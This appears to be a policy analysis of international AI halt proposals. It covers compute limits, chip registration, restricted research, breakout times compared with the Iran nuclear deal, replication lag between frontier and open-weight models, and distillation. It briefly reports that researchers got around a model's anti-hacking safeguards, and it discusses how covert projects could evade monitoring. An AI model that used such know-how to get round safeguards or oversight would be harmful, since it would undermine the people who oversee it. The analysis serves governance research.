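| Size of run | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
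| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

These times assume low-precision arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, which Scher and colleagues call optimistic. At a more cautious 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the times would be about two and a half times as long.

The training limits are meant to keep legal models well behind forbidden ones, so that a covert project has a long way to go. The main limit is a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, however, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running those models, but they hope the post-training ceiling will stop people from improving them much.

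The post-training ceiling looks like the weakest of the training limits. Much of recent models' skill at long tasks comes from post-training, and someone with sixteen unregistered H100s could exceed the ceiling in about three months. With 1,000 hidden chips, it could take just over a day.

### Registering the chips

Someone with a secret data center could ignore a ban on large training runs, so the draft also covers chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100e into a declared facility and submit a register of chip types, locations and, where possible, serial numbers. Chips in separate buildings would count as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so a government could not keep working chips by reporting them as broken. *What Would it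 Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the draft, put the threshold at eight H100e.

Inspectors would then check that the registered chips were running permitted models and not training new ones. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, whereas chips that answer users' questions hardly need to communicate outside their own group. Scher warned that this might fail if people got better at training over slow connections, and the draft would restrict research on such training.

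At the more cautious rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a project below the registration line would need about 500 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A serious covert project would therefore have to hide a much larger cluster, and its speed would depend largely on how many chips it could hide. With 10,000 H100e, the same run would take nine and a half months.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher estimates that around three factories make the main processors for all AI chips, so inspectors could track all their output. The draft would also let the United States and China cap yearly production, so that no country could build up a huge stock and then leave the treaty. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that year.

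A government might ignore those rules and seize the chips on its territory, and Scher and colleagues admit that breakout could then be quick. They considered a stricter treaty that would destroy existing chips and close the factories, after which a country might need "a decade or more" to build what it needed. They rejected it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of today's AI and thought monitoring could work. So if a country openly violated the ban, whether the treaty had required destroying chips and closing factories could determine whether breakout took a short time or ten years.

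### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues also want to limit methods, because better methods would steadily undo the limits on chips. They use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, sixteen H100s would do the work of about 1,300 today after four years, and the registration threshold would provide very little protection.

The draft's answer is a category called Restricted Research. It covers five kinds of work:

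- better training methods for general-purpose AI
- ways to train on scattered chips or to evade the training limits
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- better chip designs

The technical body would classify each project as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled projects under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

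It would also keep a list of approved techniques, and any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only those. An inspector who found an unfamiliar method in a developer's code would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research. A covert project wouldn't submit its code to anyone, so the list would slow the project only indirectly, by keeping new methods out of the legal industry whose papers and former employees the project would rely on.

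These five categories still need a working definition. The draft restricts training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computing power required, but gives no numbers for either and leaves the boundary to the technical body. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Yet a method that let a diagnostic model learn from a tenth of the data might well do the same for a general one, and its inventors might not know until they tried it. A covert project would find little new research to read under a broad interpretation of the rule, but could get ten more years of useful papers under a narrow one. The draft's effect on rebuild time therefore depends heavily on a boundary that has not yet been set.

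Scher called checking compliance with the research ban "one of our big question marks". He suggested interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside companies, and thought there were few enough top researchers to make this possible "as long as it's mainly humans that you're worried about". That condition is already weakening, because by August 2026 Anthropic's AI systems were doing about a quarter of the company's research with little supervision.

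It also affects the rules on using existing models. The draft would let people go on using them, on the view that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues write that once a model can substantially automate AI development, a treaty must control its use as well as the training of its successors, which would require more intrusive inspections. The draft's terms therefore suit the AI of 2025 better than that of late 2026. Under those terms today, a covert team could use legal models to do much of its programming.

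### Choosing the breakout time first

A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, works backwards from how long a skilled, well-funded team should need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, and sets the limits to match. Dangerous AI means a system that can improve itself without human help or one that can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons.

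Because AI helps to build better AI, the last fifth of the work toward a dangerous system might go faster than the fifth before it. A limit set at 80 percent of the way could then permit only harmless models and still let a violator finish a dangerous one before anyone noticed.

One proposal is to aim for a breakout time of two to three years. The actual time needs to be at least one year, because many institutions hold their top-level meetings only annually, and the higher target allows for poor forecasts of AI progress. If the forecast is three times too long, a three-year target still leaves one year, whereas a one-year target leaves only four months.

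Meeting that target would mean giving up some existing models. The author thinks the industry is one to two years from fully self-improving AI and that open-weight models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Destroying the strongest closed weights would therefore put everyone 18 to 32 months from the danger at the industry's current pace. The author's instinct is to destroy at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Destroying closed models that are no better than open-weight ones would not help. Former employees could repeat the lost six to eight months of work faster than they did it the first time.

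Chip limits could supply the rest. In the author's example, a pause that allowed GPT-6 and a certain number of chips per organization might have the same breakout time as one that allowed the older Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips. By the AI Futures Project's rough rule, doubling the chips makes research about 1.6 times as fast. The author is therefore in effect guessing that someone starting from Fable 5.0 would have about 1.6 times as much research left to do as someone starting from GPT-6.

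The limits would also change over time. If someone leaked a method that made AI 20 percent more efficient, the authority in charge might order the best permitted model destroyed and make the next best one the new limit. If someone released the weights of a forbidden model, the authority could cut the number of chips that any organization may hold. Similarly, Scher and colleagues' draft would let the head of the technical body lower the training limits immediately for thirty days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change.

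Reducing the number of chips would probably work better than withdrawing models, because inspectors can count chips but could not be sure of finding every copy of a model that had been on company servers for months.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows how to calculate breakout time for AI. The proposal allows for an error of a factor of two or three, but published estimates for covert projects differ by far more. Making governments state how much warning they want would still be useful, because without that target they have no reason to revise a training limit when methods improve.

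### What happened with Iran

The September proposal is modeled on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran's 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers. Iran's breakout time was then two or three months, and the American negotiators wanted at least a year.

For uranium, the calculation is fairly simple. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 28 kilograms, takes roughly 5,400 units starting from natural uranium. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of gas containing uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, which already embodied about 900 of those units. It also let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 old centrifuges, each capable of about 0.9 units a year. So the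 time for one bomb was about

(5,400 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

The negotiators used more detailed models, but these were the main quantities, and inspectors could check each one. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage and shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched material to Russia. Inspectors tracked uranium from the mines onward and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

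The calculation covered only the plants that inspectors knew about. Arms controllers treated secret plants as a separate danger, sometimes called "sneak-out", and inspectors monitored mines and workshops to prevent it. A covert AI project is closer to sneak-out, so a breakout time calculated from registered chips would be of little use for estimating how long such a project would take.

Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in stages. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, a level that takes most of the enrichment effort needed to reach weapons grade, and by 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities. Nine days later, as Scher and colleagues recount, the United States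 followed with strikes whose targets included the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. United Nations sanctions returned that September. At the start of 2026 inspectors still could not verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By September of that year, even admirers of the deal's design were calling it the former Iran deal.

According to the proposal, politics caused the Iran deal's collapse and the design was sound. That seems mostly right, since the one-year breakout margin held while both sides kept to the terms. But the margin was only useful if somebody acted in time. For about three years before the bombing, everyone involved knew that Iran's breakout time was down to weeks.

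Iran also gained knowledge that a restored deal could not remove. When the United States tried to revive the deal in 2022, American officials reportedly expected the restored limits to yield a breakout time of well under a year, because Iranian engineers now had experience with much better centrifuges. A lapse of the same length would probably do more lasting damage in AI, because a better method can multiply the useful output of every chip.

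AI also differs from uranium in ways that help or hinder inspectors. Several countries can make centrifuge parts, but only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells around 60 of them a year, for $200 million to $400 million each. But Iran had no bomb when it signed, while the world already has a large and poorly monitored stock of AI chips. A half-finished AI researcher can also do some of the research needed to finish it, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb doesn't make it easier to enrich the rest.

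### Dry tinder

If designers can choose the breakout time, they must also choose whether to get it mainly by limiting chips or methods. Plan A limits methods, because methods leak, and lets the number of chips grow enormously. Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that these chips pile up as "dry tinder" for an explosion of AI research. He thinks the explosion would take a couple of weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, but could be over in a day by 2040.

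Davidson also worries that as chips and published methods spread through the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would be able to reach superintelligence at that speed. Each would have reason to fear that another was about to try, and therefore a reason to try first.

A commenter on Forethought's post doubted that anyone could compress a year into a day. Some experiments take a week to give a result, and researchers can't design the next one until then, however many chips they have. This is a good objection to the most extreme figures, but it is less reassuring about a breakout of a few weeks, which would still be too fast for most governments.

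AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that ending a cap on training causes a sudden jump only if the cap ends abruptly and developers can then catch up with where they would have been. They may not catch up fully, because people learn from each run how to do the next. A team would do better on a run of 10²⁸ FLOP if it had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before. Under Plan A, though, companies would have that experience, because they would keep training ever larger models.

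The AI Futures Project knew about the problem, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that part of its answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each side's chips would stop working unless they regularly received coded permission from the other. If either country cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centers near it.

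Davidson thinks this could fail in several ways. Detection might take days, by which time the cheat might already have superintelligence or have copied its weights elsewhere. The cheat could also send troops to defend the data centers. His greatest worry is that the other side would decide not to act. In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation, but this plan works only if a government attacks knowing it will lose its own data centers in return. The attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

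The trade would be especially bad for China. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. After mutual destruction, each country would have only the older chips it had kept in storage, leaving China with about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but could start a war over a false alarm.

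He would rather stop the growth in chips first and let methods improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that proved safer, but a government that had spent ten years building data centers would be very reluctant to tear them down. One participant in the debate over *AI 2040* thought tight limits on chip supply alone might gain 15 to 30 years.

The main drawback is that covert projects would benefit. A member of the AI Futures Project pointed out that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little if there were billions of legal ones, but could matter a great deal if the world had dismantled its chip industry. If negotiations over restarting AI dragged on until 2040, the hidden project might by then have improved its methods tenfold or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating its research. The team has modeled such cases and doesn't think the answer is obvious.

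Terms that slow a hidden project can therefore speed up a government that seizes its own data centers, and vice versa. More legal chips and fewer new methods leave a hidden project further behind, but they shorten that government's breakout time. Fewer chips slow the government but make a small hidden cluster more valuable. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty tries to slow both by restricting training, research and, if necessary, chip production. It would still leave large data centers in the countries most able to break the treaty, and it would need a definition of forbidden research that nobody has written yet.

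## How quickly rivals have matched frontier models

Replication lag is the time between one developer reaching a capability and another matching it. AI companies have been matching each other's models in public for years, so there is plenty of evidence on how long this takes. For recent models, most published figures are between two and ten months.

Epoch AI, a research organization, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI. The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the lag in days using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, pooled results from 17 benchmarks.

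| Source | Who was catching up | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight models | 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
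| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the figures for Chinese models and for open-weight models mostly cover the same companies.

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from the rule for calling two models equal. For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model only had to beat the closed one in 5 percent of these trials to count as having caught up. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

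The Chinese figure uses a different rule, which treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Its 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. At that time, Chinese models were also well behind other open-weight models. According to *How far behind are open models*, the two groups have lagged by almost the same amount since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The early weakness of Chinese models probably explains part of the difference between their average lag of seven months and the open-weight average of three.

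The choice of benchmarks matters even more. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro matching American models about two months old, while CAISI found that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On three mathematics competitions, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent, within three points of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

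CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results. On its scale, V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12 times V4's. The mathematics scores suggest a much smaller gap because both models get nearly everything right on easy tasks, so a large difference in ability hardly changes the scores.

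Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks, which would explain why lags on private ones are almost twice as long. The difference could also come from testing errors. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. This is less likely to have affected the eight-month lag CAISI found for V4, because CAISI ran the model itself on rented chips and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. The longer lags are probably the better guide for a halt, since a covert project needs a model that can do the forbidden thing and gains nothing from a good benchmark score.

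Most of these figures also measure the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight model can match. A government planning a ban would rather know how long a new capability stays exclusive, which can be longer. In Epoch's scores, GPT-5 reached 150 points in August 2025, and the first open-weight model to beat it was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. By the first measure, K2.6 was only five months behind at its release, because the first closed model to beat its score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

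Raschka's short lags have a similar weakness. He counts from the day a closed model with an equal or higher score first became publicly available to the day the open-weight model's weights came out, which is when a follower appears closest to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, only because time had passed.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have finished but not released. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 before releasing it. Followers hold models back too, though probably for less time. The time from a laboratory first developing a capability to a rival matching it could therefore be several months longer than any figure in the table.

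### GPT-3 and o1

Earlier models took longer to match. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta offered researchers the weights of a comparable model two years later. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of such models in 2022, concluded that the main obstacle was insufficient access to computing power, followed by a shortage of machine learning and engineering expertise.

OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a much shorter lead. OpenAI released a preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days later. DeepSeek seems to have used about a tenth as much computing power as OpenAI, though this comparison relies on a guess at o1's figure in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

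Cloutier and colleagues put the same lag at 8.5 months. R1 beat o1-preview on several benchmarks, but its average on the ones they chose was 12 points lower, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with an update in May 2025. They also think the time to catch up has halved with each generation of AI, reaching 4.8 months for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. *How far behind are open models* finds instead that the gap has grown since R1. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match the first notable model of each generation, so their trend rests on about three cases, which seems too few to extrapolate from.

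### Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and Kimi K3

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and building attacks on them, the kind of capability a ban might cover. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put it about seven months ahead of the trend on a version of the ECI for hacking. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, so they could fix their software first. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

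In June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, a version of a newer model, Mythos 5, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around the safeguards. The U.S. government responded with export controls that barred foreigners from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. CyberScoop reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after weeks of negotiation in which Anthropic agreed to new safeguards.

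Sixteen days later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that it promised to publish by July 27. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

People disagree about how far behind K3 was. K3 may have beaten Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, which would make the lag about five weeks, but they kept using Fable for their own work. Raschka counts 95 days. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and thought it was at least four. He also cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged K3's pretraining to be about eight months behind. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and had "a noticeable gap in user experience", according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi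 K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

K3 was clearly behind the leading American models at hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward a working attack on each of 41 known weaknesses in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32 percent, and the leading American models averaged 76 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing on the target, which the American models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

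The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could carry out the attack, but not reliably. The network had no defenders. The set of tests was small, but the gap was too large to be due to chance.

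Axios set the launch beside Amodei's estimate as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. That is fair for general abilities, but Amodei was talking about hacking abilities, and the joint test gives little reason to think he was wrong about those.

Other cyber measurements fall at the lower end of his range or a little below it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Later that month Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but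 had not yet reached users.

The U.S. government at one point thought Fable 5 too dangerous for foreigners to use. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5 went on sale, and by then had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's general index.

### How much distillation helps

American officials blame distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) for some of this speed. The follower needs only the stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, not its weights. These answers contain worked solutions, computer code and examples of how to carry out long tasks.

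Distillation takes fairly little data. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens are enough to distill R1, while pretraining uses trillions. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. The largest had 32 billion weights and scored 73 percent on a mathematics competition, against 80 percent for R1. The smallest had 1.5 billion and scored 29 percent, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn this way.

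Epoch's rough guess is that distillation cuts the computing power needed for broad abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. Distillation can't fully replace post-training, because models seem to need their own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task. The owner of the stronger model can also stop selling access to it.

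In February 2026, Anthropic said it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, involving hundreds of fake accounts, to Moonshot, DW reported. On July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. He said the company had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale and had obtained banned Nvidia chips, according to Quartz (2026).

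In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a statement translated by CSET, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as baseless and said that many American companies distill Chinese models. When it launched K3, Moonshot had credited changes in design, training and data with making the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor. Some months before the launch, its president, Yutong Zhang, had said that a shortage of chips forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency. Both explanations of Moonshot's progress could be true even if the company also used distillation.

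The dates suggest that Fable can't have contributed much to K3. It went on sale only 37 days before K3's launch and was unavailable for part of that time, while K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026. Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining before it could have queried Fable, though it could have used Fable's answers in post-training and older Claude models before that. Mowshowitz also thinks that distillation clearly contributed to K3's performance but accounts for far from all of it. If K3's pretraining was eight months behind and the finished model six, then post-training closed about two months of the gap, whether through distillation or Moonshot's own work.

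The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation also explains K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would get very few examples of them. This explanation is plausible for K3 but doesn't hold in general. Anthropic has accused Z.ai of distillation too, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI found that it was about as good at hacking as a model from February 2026, but matched one from December 2025 overall.

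If The Decoder is right about K3, safeguards on permitted models would somewhat hinder a covert project during a halt. The project could distill those models' general skills but would have to develop the forbidden ones itself.

### What a halt would change

The measured lags are a good guide to what would happen if only the United States stopped. Chinese companies would keep their chips, staff and customers, and they could still query any American models that remained on sale. A company that has trailed by seven months for years would catch up in about seven months if the leaders stood still. That is close to Scher and colleagues' estimate of around six months.

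A covert project under an international halt would be in a different position, and most of the differences would slow it down.

The lags between frontier models and their rivals don't include the time a hidden project would spend setting up, and it would have to start from nothing or almost nothing. When GPT-5 came out, Moonshot already had a trained team, working data centers and a recent model of its own, and it still needed eight months to pass GPT-5's score.

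The project would also have no forbidden model to query. It could distill permitted ones, but these would bring it only to about the level the halt allows. If distillation cuts training time by a factor of three, a training run that would take three months with it would take nine months without it.

Followers also get help from papers, new employees and gossip. The value of this help is hard to measure directly, but the followers' budgets give a rough indication. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Z.ai and another Chinese company, MiniMax, combined, according to Epoch AI. By the AI Futures Project's rough rule, a tenth of the computing power gives a fifth of the research speed. A company with that little computing power that relied entirely on its own research would fall almost ten months further behind every year. Z.ai did not fall behind at that rate,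 and by CAISI's measure it was about six months behind in June 2026. Either the rule exaggerates the importance of computing power or most of Z.ai's speed came from other people's work.

If rivals kept up by drawing on other people's work, a halt that cut off that work would slow a covert project a great deal. With a tenth of a frontier company's computing power, the project would need about 30 months to make six months' worth of frontier progress. How much outside work it lost would depend on the halt's terms. Under Plan A it could still read about nearly every new method, but Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would stop much of that research. Under either agreement, it could no longer hire openly. Most hidden projects would also have fewer chips than the companies in these comparisons. American officials say some of those companies used smuggled chips.

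Other differences would help the project. Its target would be fixed, and it would not have to spend chips on serving customers or preparing the next release. It could pursue one banned skill, such as hacking, and ignore the rest. Each newly published method would make the same target easier to reach, whereas in an open race the leaders use the method too and move further ahead. The project could also use its model as soon as training finished, without months of safety testing.

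Epoch suggests that rivals put more effort into a method once they know it works, as runners did after someone first ran a mile in under four minutes. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Even after a halt, a covert project rebuilding a capability that had already existed would have the same encouragement. But Epoch points out that a follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run.

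In *2028* (2026), Anthropic argues that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and China's access to restricted chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and is lobbying for both measures, so it has reasons to give a high figure. But the followers in its scenario can still hire freely, read published papers and build data centers openly. A covert project without stolen weights or former insiders would lack many of these advantages. Even with a fixed target, it would probably need longer than the four to ten months that open competitors have taken.

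## Whether methods would be rediscovered or forgotten

AI companies in an open race learn a great deal from one another. A halt could cut a covert project off from most of that help, leaving it to rediscover some methods on its own. It would probably succeed with many of them, because people working separately have often reached the same important ideas. Skills are easier to lose, because they can fade without practice.

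### How often people make the same discovery

Multiple discovery means two or more people or groups make the same finding independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?"

Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961 and hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post). On this view, a discovery truly made only once is the exception that needs explaining.

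Merton gives the example of the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death. Other scientists made them again. If AI is similar, destroying a company's secret methods would cause a delay, but somebody would eventually rediscover them.

However, this argument depends on enough competent people working on the problem. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody can say how many people are enough to make a solution likely. He was criticizing funders who wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication" by paying for only one or a few projects on each problem, which he warned might make a discovery "anything but inevitable". A halt would deliberately reduce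 the number of people working on each problem, which could have the same effect.

Critics also attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what counts as the same discovery, as the management scholar Michaël Bikard recounts in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. Two people may reach similar results by different routes, or one may have copied the other. For example, Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently started after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber.

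That example comes from Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* he reviewed about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and tried to exclude plain copying. He found multiple efforts behind 105 of them, including failed attempts and workable designs that nobody built. In 72 cases, or 38 percent, at least two efforts succeeded or came close. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's 38 percent doesn't support "almost all", although some of the unsuccessful efforts would presumably have succeeded if they had continued.

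### Most findings have no twin

Duplicates are much rarer in everyday research. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field suits the question well because each protein has one right answer. Journals also require scientists to deposit their results in a shared database, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months, until publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 cases in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before either result became public. These races involved about 5 percent of the field's projects from 1999 to 2017.

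The scientists estimated a 27 percent chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication, but the true figure was about 3 percent.

*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) instead used citations to find twin discoveries. Later authors tend to cite two papers side by side when they think both deserve credit for a discovery, and an automated search for such citations found 10,927 pairs. That is few for a database of 29 million papers, but the search can find only papers that later authors cite fairly often, so it is better suited to studying twin discoveries than to estimating how common they are.

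In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy worked out how long a lost finding would stay lost at such rates. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent, so most papers would probably stay lost for decades.

This result depends heavily on the period the percentage covers. Hill and Stein's 3 percent covers only the few months before publication. If that period is four months, and rivals kept arriving at the same rate, there would be only about a 16 percent chance that nobody would find the same structure within 20 years.

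Important problems also attract more rivals. The most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, and so a 12 percent chance of remaining undiscovered after 20 years. He concludes that core scientific knowledge is robust but more peripheral ideas are not. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only after their discovery are the most fragile, because few people are looking for them.

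There is some historical evidence that scientists cut off from each other can fail to rediscover each other's work. After the First World War broke out, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' research topics grew further apart each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, while Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

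A covert AI project with few outside contacts would probably drift in the same way, finding the big ideas but missing many small ones. The project could then need much more computing power, because much of the gain in AI efficiency comes from small improvements whose effects multiply. Ten independent changes that each cut the computing power needed by 10 percent would together cut it by about 65 percent.

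### What happens when the field shrinks

A simple model gives a sense of how much a halt could slow rediscovery. Suppose the groups in a field would between them find a method m times in an average period, if each kept working without hearing about the others. The chance that at least one group finds it in that period is

P = 1 − e^(−m)

where e is about 2.718. With m = 1 the chance is 63 percent, because luck sometimes produces two finds and sometimes none.

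If a halt cuts the field to a tenth of its size and the remaining groups are as good as the ones that left, m also falls to a tenth of its previous value.

| Expected finds per year in the full field | Chance of a find within a year, full field | Chance within a year, a tenth of the field | Average wait, a tenth of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.5% | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 5% | 20 years |
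| 1 | 63% | 10% | 10 years |
| 5 | 99% | 39% | 2 years |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 86% | 6 months |

A method that twenty groups were about to find would still turn up within months, but one that the whole field would have found about once a year could take a decade.

Potter's count gives a rough idea of where famous inventions would fall in this table. Among discoveries that somebody makes, the model predicts that the share with at least two finders is

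1 − m ÷ (e^m − 1)

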